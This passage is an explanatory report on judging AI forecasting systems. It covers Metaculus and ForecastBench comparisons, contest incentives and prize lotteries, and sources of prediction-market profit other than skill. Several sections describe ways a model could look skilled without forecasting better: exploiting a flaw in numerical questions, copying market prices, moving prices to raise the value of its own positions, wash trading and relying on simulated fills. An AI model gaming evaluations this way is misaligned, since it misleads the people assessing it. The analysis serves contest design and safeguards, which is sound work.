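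Metaculus compares the teams by head-to-head scores, which are peer scores with only two participants. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to them giving that outcome 50% when the bots gave it 49.9%. The 20-point gap of mid-2025 is equivalent to 50% against 41%.

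The summer result is closer to a tie than the spring one, but less precise. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from the bots trailing by about 6.6 points to leading by about 6.1. The spring interval was narrower, from −4.87 to +2.37, so the spring tournament is stronger evidence against a large difference in either direction.

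In the spring contest, Metaculus chose the professionals based on their record on the site and how clearly they explained their reasoning. The bots answered 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered a random sample of 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by ranking all 173 entrants on the questions the professionals did not answer, so lucky answers that helped a bot get onto the team did not count in the comparison.

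The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes, which gave them slightly fresher news, but they could not see what the professionals had said. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

The professionals had the better log score on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were close enough to count as a tie. Counting wins would have given the professionals a clear victory, because a split that uneven would have had only about a 1% chance if each team had been equally likely to win each question.

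The result also depends on team size. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. In spring, the best single bot trailed the professionals' team by 4.51 points. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually in spring, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot, compared with four in summer. A team of ten good bots comes close to a team of ten professionals, but this does not mean one bot is as good as one professional.

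In spring, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers and worse on the rest, although the samples were small. Some of the numerical questions had a flaw that let bots raise their scores without knowing anything about the subject. If a question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver, a bot could put all its probability on whole numbers and none on the decimals between them. People could not easily do the same because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus converted such questions to a format without this advantage.

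These results also depend on the whole system, not only the model. The best of Metaculus's own bots, which used GPT-5.1 with a standard prompt and a news search, came 18th among the 173. The winner, GreeneiBot2, combined several research tools and averaged repeated forecasts.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the summer Metaculus Cup. The news agency AFP reported that no AI had won the contest before. Anyone may enter, so the human entrants are self-selected and range from beginners to some of the best forecasters on the site. Developers also choose which bots to enter.

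According to Astral Codex Ten, a Cup season has about fifty questions, which is few for separating the leaders. In the spring bot tournament, the winner's scores had a standard deviation of about 32 points per question. If Cup scores vary as much, a total over fifty questions has a standard error of more than 200 points. In the 20 August standings that de Neufville reproduced, the leading bot, laertes, was 40 points ahead of the best human and 128 ahead of the bot in fifth place. Even if Cup scores vary only half as much, these gaps could easily be luck.

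AI systems held five of the top ten places at about that time. This is better evidence of their strength than the winner's margin, because one lucky entrant could not have produced it. However, similar systems may make the same lucky guesses.

In November, Alexander (2026) cited the Cup and ForecastBench in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. He estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. He considers it an open problem how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

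### ForecastBench

On ForecastBench, people and AI systems have mostly answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while AI systems keep answering new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, therefore has to adjust for question difficulty.

As a simplified example, suppose a group of people had a Brier score of 0.16 on questions from 2024, and a new AI system scored 0.10 on questions from 2026. An older model answered both sets and scored 0.20 on the first and 0.12 on the second. The people beat the older model by 0.04 and the new system beat it by 0.02, so after adjusting for difficulty, the people rank higher despite their worse raw score. This assumes that the older model was equally skilled on both sets, and that the newer questions would have been easier for people by the same amount as they were for the older model.

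ForecastBench publishes its results as an index. As Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. The published numbers fit the formula

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score),

where the Brier score is the adjusted score plus an anchor, a common amount that puts everyone back on the usual scale.

A change in the anchor can move the index even when nobody's forecasts have changed. In Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from spring 2026, the superforecasters have an index of 80.3 on market questions and the best AI has 75.8. *The copier line* reports that the superforecasters' index then fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, because the anchor rose by 36.9%. These figures are consistent with the anchor rising from 0.056 to 0.077, which would raise the superforecasters' Brier score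 from 0.039 to 0.060 and lower their index from 80.3 to 75.6.

Changing the anchor also changes percentage comparisons. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, wrote in spring that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With the later anchor, it would have been only about a third larger for the same forecasts.

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions in May 2026. The benchmark generates these questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. In July, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions too. Those come from forecasting sites and exchanges, and are more often about one-off events. Developers submit their own systems, which may combine several models and use any tools.

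*The copier line* reports that Cassi led by one index point on market questions in the August table, and that the superforecasters' scores are based on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. At that level, one point is about 0.005 in Brier score. By MacKay's rule of thumb, forecasters who typically differ by 10 percentage points would need a Brier gap of about 0.026 over 57 questions before luck became an implausible explanation. The institute calls the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

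Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone in July 2024 and did little updating. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and Good Judgment points to trial evidence that teams beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its description of the human baseline matters because "parity" with these forecasters may not mean parity with the best that people can do. Good Judgment also cited large leads by Metaculus's professionals over the bots, but the spring and summer results no longer support that claim.

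A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint. ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any one member. Both objections can be right, because a median of people working alone is probably better than most individuals and worse than a team that discusses the questions.

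Neither comparison shows that an AI beats the market. *The copier line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. On such questions, a system can look like a superforecaster by staying close to the price, without much judgment of its own. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026, which would remove the two-year gap but not the help from seeing market prices.

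### Why an honest forecaster may never come first

Ranks also affect what forecasters choose to report. Suppose every question in a contest depends on one event with a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and has a Brier score of 0.25. Two others know just as much, but one says 100% and the other says 0%. One of them will score 0 and the other 1, so the honest forecaster never comes first, despite having the best expected score (0.25 compared with 0.50). A developer allowed to enter two bots could have one say 100% and the other 0%.

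The problem shrinks with more independent questions and grows with more entrants. Suppose the questions are now separate events, each with a 50% chance, and the honest forecaster competes with gamblers who answer 0% or 100% at random. A gambler beats the honest forecaster if fewer than a quarter of its answers are wrong. The table shows the chance that at least one gambler beats the honest forecaster.

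| Questions | 1 gambler | 100 gamblers | 1,000 gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 45% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.5% | 14% |

Real contests have easier questions and few entrants this reckless, but the table shows why a contest with fifty questions can work well for ten people and less well for a thousand. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) argues that trying to finish among the top few is a different aim from trying to be accurate, and that this has a greater effect when there are fewer questions.

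Milder exaggeration can help a forecaster even against one honest rival. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models a forecaster who wants to beat another forecaster as well as get a good score. Such a forecaster should typically move its forecasts towards 0 or 1.

Suppose two people both believe that an event has a 70% chance. If one reports 70%, the other can report 71% and win whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. This exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001. If the honest person expects it, their best reply is to report 72%, and so on. Lichtendahl and Winkler study where this process settles when both people care about winning. They also show how someone receiving the forecasts can correct for the exaggeration.

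A forecaster in the lead has the opposite incentive. Suppose it is 0.10 ahead on total Brier score with one question left. It believes the event has a 90% chance, and its only rival has said 50%. If it says 90% and the event does not happen, it loses 0.56 to the rival and loses the contest. If it says anything from 50% to 59%, it cannot lose. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that the best forecaster can have a reason to hedge like this no matter how many questions there are. Two rivals stay nearly honest if they are uncertain enough about each other's skill and about the outcomes.

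Some winners have admitted to strategic forecasting. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) reports that the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a data science platform, confessed to skewing the predictions. The winner of a forecasting contest on Astral Codex Ten also said he had aimed to win rather than to be accurate. These admissions don't show how common the practice is, because few people who exaggerate their forecasts and lose have reason to mention it.

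Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found these incentives on several sites. Metaculus tournaments paid prizes to the top few forecasters, which encouraged people to distort their probabilities and keep useful information to themselves. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used a scoring rule that was not proper.

*Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* points out that competing over rank is zero-sum, so a forecaster does better by guarding good evidence and methods. That hurts the crowd's forecast, which improves when its members share what they know. People near the bottom of the ranking may also stop taking part, although their forecasts could still contribute to the crowd's.

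Metaculus changed its tournament rules in March 2024. It now divides the prize money among everyone with a positive total, in proportion to the square of the total. This is gentler than a single prize, but squaring still rewards risk. If other people's totals stay fixed and the chance of a negative total is small, a forecaster's expected prize depends on

average of (total²) = (average total)² + variance of the total.

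Riskier forecasts raise the variance of the total score. But when questions are independent, the average total grows in proportion to the number of questions, so its square grows much faster than the variance. For a forecaster who averages 10 points per question with a standard deviation of 30, the variance is 18% of the squared average total over 50 questions and 3% over 300. If every question depends on the same event, the ratio does not fall. Metaculus therefore calls the method "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions, and gives closely related questions less weight.

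### Giving the prize by lottery

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, restore honesty to contests with a single prize by holding a lottery in which better scores buy a better chance. Let s be one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. With n forecasters and one question, each wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own s − average s of the others).

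A forecaster's chance of winning now rises linearly with its score, so it maximizes that chance by maximizing its expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, it does this by reporting the probabilities it actually believes.

In the example with one 50% event, the honest forecaster has s = 0.75, and the two gamblers have 1 and 0. The honest forecaster wins with probability 1/3 + 1/3 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 42%, instead of 0%. The gambler who turns out to be right wins 54% of the time and the one who is wrong wins 4% of the time, so each has a 29% chance before the event.

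The drawback of the lottery is that skill has only a small effect on who wins. Suppose the true probability is always 80%, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 60%. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.04, so the better forecaster wins the lottery 52% of the time. If a single lottery is held after a thousand questions, based on average scores, the better forecaster's chance of winning is still 52%.

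For longer contests, Witkowski and colleagues propose a separate lottery for each question. The winner of each lottery gets a point, and the forecaster with the most points gets the prize. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honest reporting remains the best strategy as long as forecasters believe the questions' outcomes are independent of each other.

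But this method still needs far more questions than an ordinary contest. The lotteries need about 1,700 questions to give the better of the two forecasters a 95% chance of finishing ahead. If both report what they believe and the best total Brier score wins, about 43 are enough. With the 297 questions in the spring bot tournament, the better forecaster would have only about a 75% chance under the lotteries.

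*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* offers a compromise that needs fewer questions. It also picks the winner at random, but the odds of winning rise much more steeply with total score, and it accepts forecasts that are only nearly honest. The number of questions needed grows with log n, where n is the number of forecasters, compared with n log n for the question-by-question lotteries. Going from 10 forecasters to 1,000 triples the number of questions needed under the compromise and multiplies it by 300 under the lotteries.

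Organisers may hesitate to choose a winner by lottery, because the most accurate forecaster could lose. *WOMAC* (2025) avoids lotteries and addresses the noise in outcomes, which lets weaker forecasters win by luck and tempts stronger ones to imitate them. It compares each forecaster's predictions with the combination of the others' predictions that best fits the outcomes, instead of with the outcomes themselves. This removes much of the luck, but a forecaster who knows something nobody else does may get too little credit for it.

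## How can a trader profit in a thin market without forecasting better?

Before fees, a trader's average profit per contract is the share of its contracts that pay out minus the average price it paid. A trader can therefore make more money by paying less, without picking winners any more often.

Joshua Della Vedova looked for this effect in 222 million prediction market trades. According to *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Quantpedia's summary of the study, retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. The automated traders bought more than eight days before settlement on average, compared with about three days for casual traders. This timing accounted for roughly 70% of their advantage, and better prices accounted for the rest.

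Della Vedova concludes that execution, meaning when and at what price people trade, determines who profits. But a trader who buys at 50 cents before the price climbs to 85 may also have forecast better than other traders, and a win rate can't show whether they did. Other sources of profit depend less on forecasting.

### Stale offers and prices that don't add up

Traders who post offers and wait are called makers, and those who accept the offers are called takers. Suppose a maker is offering 100 contracts at 60 cents when a news report raises the chance of the event to 95%. Whoever reads the report first can buy all 100, for an expected gain of $35. A minute later everyone, including the maker, agrees on 95%, so the buyer was faster than others but no better at judging the news.

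Makers protect themselves by avoiding offers at prices that news could soon make wrong. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) describes this in Polymarket contracts on whether bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. Makers offer far fewer contracts when the result is still too close to call near the end.

A trader can also profit through arbitrage, by buying contracts whose prices are inconsistent. If contracts on the three possible results of a football match cost 40, 35 and 22 cents, a trader can buy all three for 97 cents and collect $1 whatever the result. Small gaps like this one can persist because of fees. On Kalshi, a trader accepting existing offers would pay about 4.5 cents in fees on the three purchases, more than the 3-cent gain.

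Prices in different markets can also be inconsistent with each other. Suppose "Team A wins" costs 55 cents and "Team A wins by at least two goals" costs 58, even though the second can't be more likely than the first. A trader who buys Yes on the first and No on the second pays 55 + 42 = 97 cents. The pair pays out $2 if the team wins by one goal and $1 otherwise.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made $40 million from both kinds of arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. This arbitrage carried some risk, because a trader who bought one contract but failed to buy the other was left with an ordinary bet.

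The simplest arbitrage opportunities now seem to be rare. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) searched more than 75 million order book snapshots from 3,042 basketball markets and found only seven occasions during games when a trader could have locked in a profit by trading both sides of one contract, with at least $10 available to trade. Saguillo and colleagues' count also included arbitrage in markets with several outcomes and across pairs of related markets, where contradictory prices are harder to spot.

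### Earning money from both sides

A maker who buys 100 contracts at 59 cents from one trader and sells 100 at 61 to another earns $2 whatever happens. The danger is that some takers know more than the maker. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, give the condition for a maker to break even:

spread income + (1 − α) × overpayment ≥ α × loss.

Here α is the share of contracts traded by informed takers, the loss is how much the maker loses on each of those contracts, and the overpayment is how much other takers pay above fair value per contract. If informed takers trade 5% of contracts and the maker loses 60 cents on each, those losses average 3 cents across all contracts traded. With 1 cent of spread income per contract, the maker needs the other takers to overpay by about 2.1 cents per contract to break even.

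Takers overpay on Kalshi. Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million trades and found that makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in markets about a single person or company, and 0.82 cents in markets on subjects such as inflation and share indices. In the first group, 61% of the contracts takers bought were Yes contracts, but markets that settled Yes accounted for only about a third of trading. Makers won on 63.4% of contracts, gaining an average of 16 cents on each win and losing an average of 23 cents on each loss.

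Most makers hold their contracts until settlement. *Who Aggregates Information?* finds the same pattern in the bitcoin contracts, where regular makers received 91.4% of their profit at settlement. Over about 24 hours, makers gained $45,300 and retail traders lost $66,700.

Some of this profit comes from a forecast, though a very general one. Makers who know that Yes contracts cost a little too much on average can profit without researching any particular event. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds a related pattern, in which contracts on unlikely outcomes lose money and contracts on likely ones gain. If 5-cent contracts pay out 4% of the time, a model can sell them at an average profit of 1 cent each before fees. If it forecasts 4% every time, it also beats the price on the Brier score, but by an average of only 0.0001 per question.

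### Knowing the answer, or reading the rules

Before the Super Bowl in February 2026, Kalshi traders bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a Wall Street Journal report that a relative had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity members then bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos didn't attend.

Makers still came out $29,274 ahead. They collected about $98,000 from people who had bought Yes, so they lost about $69,000 to those who had bought No. Over the whole market, makers gained more from other traders' mistakes than they lost to well-informed traders.

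A scoring rule would have rewarded the fraternity members too, because they had better forecasts for this event. But an inside tip improves the score on only one of the questions being averaged, whereas a trader can stake a whole account on it. Bartlett and O'Hara cite an estimate by Mitts and Ofir of $143 million in anomalous profit on Polymarket and Kalshi. Mitts and Ofir reached this figure by screening for suspicious trading, so it may include traders who were only lucky.

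Other traders profit from reading the rules more carefully. Suppose a contract's title asks whether a minister will resign by 31 March, but the rules require the minister to have left office by then. Traders who read only the title think a resignation announcement is likely and pay 80 cents for Yes. No then costs 20 cents, but it is worth 70 cents if the chance of a departure by that date is 30%. In the Astral Codex Ten essay on AI forecasters, Alexander complains that people exploit such gaps between a contract's rules and its common-sense meaning.

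Sometimes no outcome allowed by the rules matches what happened. Saguillo and colleagues describe a Polymarket contract on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship that could pay out on only one winner, but officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. When traders dispute a Polymarket settlement, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and a few large holders can have considerable influence. A trader in such a contract has to forecast the vote as well as the event, and so does a forecaster whose score uses the official settlement as the outcome.

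### Raising the value of one's own position

If a contest values open positions at market prices, a trader can also look successful by moving those prices. Suppose a model holds 1,000 contracts in a thin market with a bid of 38 cents and an ask of 42. At the midpoint of 40 cents, they are worth $400. Only 20 contracts are on offer at 42 cents, and the next offer is at 60. If the model buys those 20 for $8.40, the midpoint rises to 49 cents and its original holding is valued at $490.

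Valuing positions at the bid prevents this jump, but the model could still inflate the value by posting its own bid of 55 cents for a single contract. Its 1,000 contracts would then appear to be worth $550, even though nobody else is bidding more than 38 cents. The same effect can occur without deliberate manipulation, when a model buys more of a contract priced below its forecast.

A person with two accounts can also trade with themselves, which is called wash trading. If the bid is 20 cents and the ask is 80, a trade between the two accounts at 75 cents sets the last traded price and adds to the market's volume. This costs only fees, unless another trader fills one account's order before the other account does. As *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* notes, one person may use several Polymarket accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell which trades are genuine.

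Other traders may take a long time to correct a distorted price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade with a virtual currency that they could donate to charity at the time. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or leave it alone, then compared average prices between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down.

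| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the gap remained after two months, although the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about 3 to 8 points. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that traders treat the price as evidence about the event, so a modest distortion can change their beliefs. Prices recovered further in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on Metaculus. A follow-up experiment with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

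The experiment included only markets where a 5-point change would have cost about $2 or less, so it doesn't show how long a distortion would last in a large market. In an earlier experiment with racetrack bets, the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes, but the researcher cancelled the bets before the races.

A price distortion that lasts for weeks can make a losing trade look profitable. Suppose a contract is correctly priced at 50 cents and a trader pushes the price to 55, paying about 52.5 cents per contract on average. If the price falls back as it did on Manifold, it will be near 53.75 cents a week later. A contest that values holdings at market prices would show a gain of 1.25 cents per contract, but the trader can expect to lose 2.5 cents per contract at settlement. Selling early wouldn't capture the gain, because the sale would push the price back down.

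### Imaginary trades and weak prices

A simulated trading test can show profits that nobody could have earned. The simplest error is to let a model buy 1,000 contracts at a price where only 20 were available. A less obvious error is to assume that someone accepts every offer the model posts.

Suppose a model offers to buy contracts at 59 cents in 100 markets. In half, good news makes the contract worth 70 cents, and in the other half, bad news makes it worth 50. A simulation that fills every order shows an average profit of 1 cent per contract. In a real market, traders who have read the news sell to the model only when the contract is worth 50 cents, so the model loses 9 cents on each contract it buys.

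Records of real trades can also overstate forecasting skill. Polymarket matches orders on its own computers and settles them on a blockchain afterwards, and some matches never settle. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes an account that won 286 of the 287 positions it let settle in five-minute cryptocurrency markets. It kept its winning trades and cancelled losing ones once the outcome was known. A record containing only settled trades would make this account look like an almost perfect forecaster.

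Thin markets also distort market-relative scores, because a poor price is easy to beat. Suppose the bid is 20 cents, the ask is 80 cents and the true probability is 30%. The midpoint is 50 cents, so a model that forecasts 35% has an expected market-relative Brier score of +0.0375. That is about five times the score of the best entry in the archive that Gu and colleagues studied. Yet the model can't profit by accepting either offer, because Yes costs 80 cents and is worth 30, and No costs 80 cents and is worth 70.

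Even a small price distortion matters because good models beat the market by small margins. If someone pushes a correct price 5 points away from the truth, a model that keeps forecasting the original price beats the market's score by 0.0025 on average. The five entries in the archive that beat the market did so by 0.0028 to 0.0076.

### What one trade costs

Trading costs can also hide real skill. On Kalshi, according to the trade publication InGame (2026), a taker who buys C contracts at price P pays

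fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P).

Kalshi gave the same formula in a 2022 filing with its regulator. The fee is highest for a contract priced at 50 cents, at 1.75 cents per contract, and Kalshi charges no further fee at settlement. Makers pay less. InGame reports that they pay a quarter of the taker's fee, while the data company Allium reports that they pay nothing under the standard schedule, with exceptions for some series of contracts.

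The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which a model bought 400 contracts when the quoted midpoint was 60 cents.

| Contracts | Price | Cost | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 cents | $61.00 | $1.67 |
| 200 | 63 cents | $126.00 | $3.26 |
| 100 | 66 cents | $66.00 | $1.57 |
| **400** | **63.25 cents on average** | **$253.00** | **$6.50** |

The total is $259.50, or 64.9 cents per contract. If the event happens, the profit is $140.50 instead of the $160 it would have been at the quoted price.

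Now suppose the model's forecast was 64% and exactly right, so it was more accurate than the 60-cent price. If every contract had cost 60 cents, with no fees, the expected profit would have been $16. Slippage (the extra cost of buying above the quoted price) and fees turn that into an expected loss of $3.50. Buying only the 100 cheapest contracts would be better, but the expected profit would be just $1.33.

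The model could instead offer to buy at 60 cents and wait. If it bought all 400 contracts this way, it would pay at most $1.68 in fees and keep most of the $16. But traders would be most eager to sell when they had news that the contracts were worth less.

Trading costs more in thin markets. InGame reports spreads of 1 to 2 cents in busy markets and 5 to 10 cents or more in thin ones. For a contract near 50 cents, a taker who holds to settlement needs an edge of about 2.75 percentage points to cover the fee and half of a 2-cent spread. With a 10-cent spread, the taker needs about 6.75 points. A taker who sells before settlement pays these costs again.

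Rounding makes very small trades proportionally more expensive. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* explains that most customers' balances move in whole cents. Under its rules, someone who buys a single contract at 5 cents pays a 1-cent fee, a fifth of the stake, although the fee formula gives only a third of a cent. Larger orders avoid most of this extra cost, so a trial that makes many tiny bets may understate what the same forecasts would earn at a larger scale.

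### Profit has a ceiling

A trader with more money can't always earn more from the same forecast. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, its true probability is 70%, and the price rises by 1 cent for every 100 contracts bought. A trader who knows the true probability buys 1,000 contracts, at which point the price reaches 70 cents. The average price is 65 cents, so the expected profit is $50. In general, if each contract bought raises the price by c,

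maximum expected profit = edge² / (2c).

The trader's wealth doesn't appear in this formula. An expected profit of $50 is a 5% return for a trader with $1,000 and a 0.005% return for one with $1 million. A high percentage return on a small account is therefore weak evidence that a larger account could earn the same percentage. The $200 live trial by Gu and colleagues and Preseen, with its claimed starting stake of $35, both had the advantage of a small account.

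Competitors quickly reduce the maximum profit because it is proportional to the square of the edge. If another AI system has already moved the price from 60 to 65 cents, the edge is half as large and the maximum profit falls from $50 to $12.50. If the other system has the same forecast and trades first, no profit is left. A model's profits can therefore shrink while its forecasts stay just as accurate, which fits the account by Preseen's founder of competition on Kalshi. Alexander expects that if AI forecasters keep improving, they will mostly compete with one another for the money that sports fans lose.

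The markets have also grown. Bartlett and O'Hara put Kalshi's trading volume at just over $4.1 billion in February 2026. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts it at about $142 billion in the third quarter, or $47 billion a month. The two sources may count volume differently, but growth on this scale gives traders room for larger bets in at least some markets.

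Volume is a rough guide to how much a forecaster could have earned. Nearly half of Kalshi's third-quarter volume came from parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. On the day Polymarket's US exchange opened parlays to the public, it reported $8.7 million of volume for the previous day, but takers had staked only $1.2 million of that (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

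Fees have changed too. Polymarket's international exchange charged nothing for most of 2025, then introduced fees in most markets in early 2026, according to InGame. In August 2026, Kalshi began charging makers on most parlays, at half the taker's rate. Tupikova writes that quoting parlays had been a lasting source of profit for anyone who could price the connections between the bets. The same program making the same trades would have earned less after these fees began, so returns from different periods don't show whether a model has improved.

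### Most accounts lose money

The Motley Fool's *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* (November 2026) reported on about 313,000 Polymarket accounts that traded in 210 busy markets. More than 82% of them lost money on bets that settled in 2025. The median loss was 16 cents, and about 95% of accounts finished within $100 of breaking even. Among accounts that spent at least $1,000, 73% lost money. The top 1% of winning accounts made about 85% of all profits.

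Profits from betting on the 2026 US midterm elections were even more concentrated. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes an analysis in which more than half of accounts lost money and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million.

Losses on Kalshi's parlays have been heavy. *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers about $7.1 billion in bets since September 2025. The fees and losses in its title total about 14 cents per dollar bet. *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026) reports that New York City Council investigators found disproportionate losses in individual accounts compared with institutional ones.

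These figures make "more profitable than most human traders" a low standard for an AI system. A model that never placed a bet would have finished ahead of 82% of the accounts in the Motley Fool analysis. The figures also describe accounts, not people, and some accounts belong to automated traders.

### Safeguards for a trading contest

A contest organiser can require a minimum depth, for example by including only markets where a model could buy $500 of contracts within 2 cents of the midpoint. Prices in these markets are harder to move and give market-relative scores a stronger baseline. But the rule also excludes the thin markets where prices are most likely to be wrong and a good forecaster may have the most to add.

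Averaging prices over time protects against brief distortions. If someone pushes a price from 60 to 90 cents for one minute, the 24-hour average moves by only 0.02 cents. A 24-hour average would do little to correct distortions as persistent as those on Manifold. It also reacts slowly to real news, so a model with up-to-date information could easily beat it. Average prices are therefore better suited to valuing open positions than to serving as the benchmark in a market-relative score, which should use the price at the time of the forecast.

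Waiting for every position to settle removes the need to value open contracts. The organiser has to include all positions still open on the closing date, or a model could sell its winners and leave its losers out of the results. Waiting can delay the final ranking by months, and it doesn't remove profits from arbitrage, market making or private information.

To see where a profit came from, outsiders need a full log of the model's orders, including cancelled and unfilled ones, and the offers available at the time. Suppose a model buys at 58 cents when the midpoint between the best bid and ask is 60. A minute later the midpoint is 75, and the contract eventually pays $1. Of the 42-cent profit, 2 cents came from buying below the midpoint, 15 from the price change in the first minute and 25 from later price changes. If most of a model's profit over hundreds of trades comes from the first minute,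 the model is probably reacting to news faster than other traders.

The result of such a split depends on the reference price. Quantpedia reports that when Della Vedova used the average traded price, a common choice in finance, traders' execution skill appeared only a fifth as persistent. An organiser should therefore choose the reference price before the contest begins.

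## How can a Brier or log score improve without better forecasting?

Market prices are public, so a model can get good Brier and log scores without any other information about the event. If it repeats the price on every question, its scores exactly match the market's. Its market-relative score is then zero, and so is its profit, because a forecast equal to the price gives no reason to bet.

A model can copy crowd forecasts unintentionally. Paleka and colleagues point out that these forecasts may appear in its training data or search results. For questions that are still open, ForecastBench uses the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome, so a system that repeats that forecast gets a perfect score.

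### How much models gain from seeing the price

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They tested models on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, with and without the market price in the prompt. They blocked the largest prediction market sites so the models could not look up the price.

| Forecaster | Brier score without the price | Brier score with the price |
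|---|---|---|
| Language model, no search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Language model with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

Both models scored better when they saw the price. But the model without search would have scored even better by copying the price from its prompt. So would the best overall model in ForecastBench's original results, which saw the price and scored 0.109 on these questions.

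Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports the same effect in 46 pairs of ForecastBench entries from 17 models. The two entries in each pair differed only in whether the prompt included the price. With the price, all 17 models made forecasts closer to it and improved their Brier scores, by a median of 0.033.

In the July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, better than all 130 language model entries. The best entry scored 0.100, and 14 of the top 15 had seen the price. Ranking by market-relative score would have shown that every entry did worse than the price, but it would have left the order unchanged, because on a shared set of questions it compares every entry with the same number. An entry that copied the price exactly would have ranked first under either score.

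### Testing what a model adds to the price

Like GPT-5.5 (B) in the archive of Gu and colleagues, a model can lose to the price and still know something that the price doesn't reflect. To test for this, researchers combine the two and check whether the combination beats the price alone. Suppose they move the price a fraction λ of the way towards the model's forecast. If k is again the share of the model's disagreement that is justified, the blend's expected market-relative Brier score is

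(2kλ − λ²)(p − b)².

This is highest when λ = k, where it equals k²(p − b)².

Suppose a model's forecast differs from the market price by 20 points on every question, and the true probability lies halfway between the two. The model's market-relative score is zero, the same as that of a model that copies the price. But averaging its forecast with the price beats the price alone by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, while averaging the copier's forecast with the price gives no improvement.

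*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four language models on 4,974 settled questions that already had forecasts from a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. The language models could not search and did not see the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was 0.0946, much worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. But combining the models with the existing forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the existing forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

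The gain depended on the source of the existing forecast. It was 0.0037 on the play-money site Manifold and 0.0048 on INFER, a crowd forecasting site, but only 0.0004 on Polymarket, where the interval includes zero. Within these sources, the gain was also smaller when more people had taken part. In a separate comparison, showing the models the existing forecast roughly halved what they added to it, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the overall gain was similar in size but too uncertain to confirm the result.

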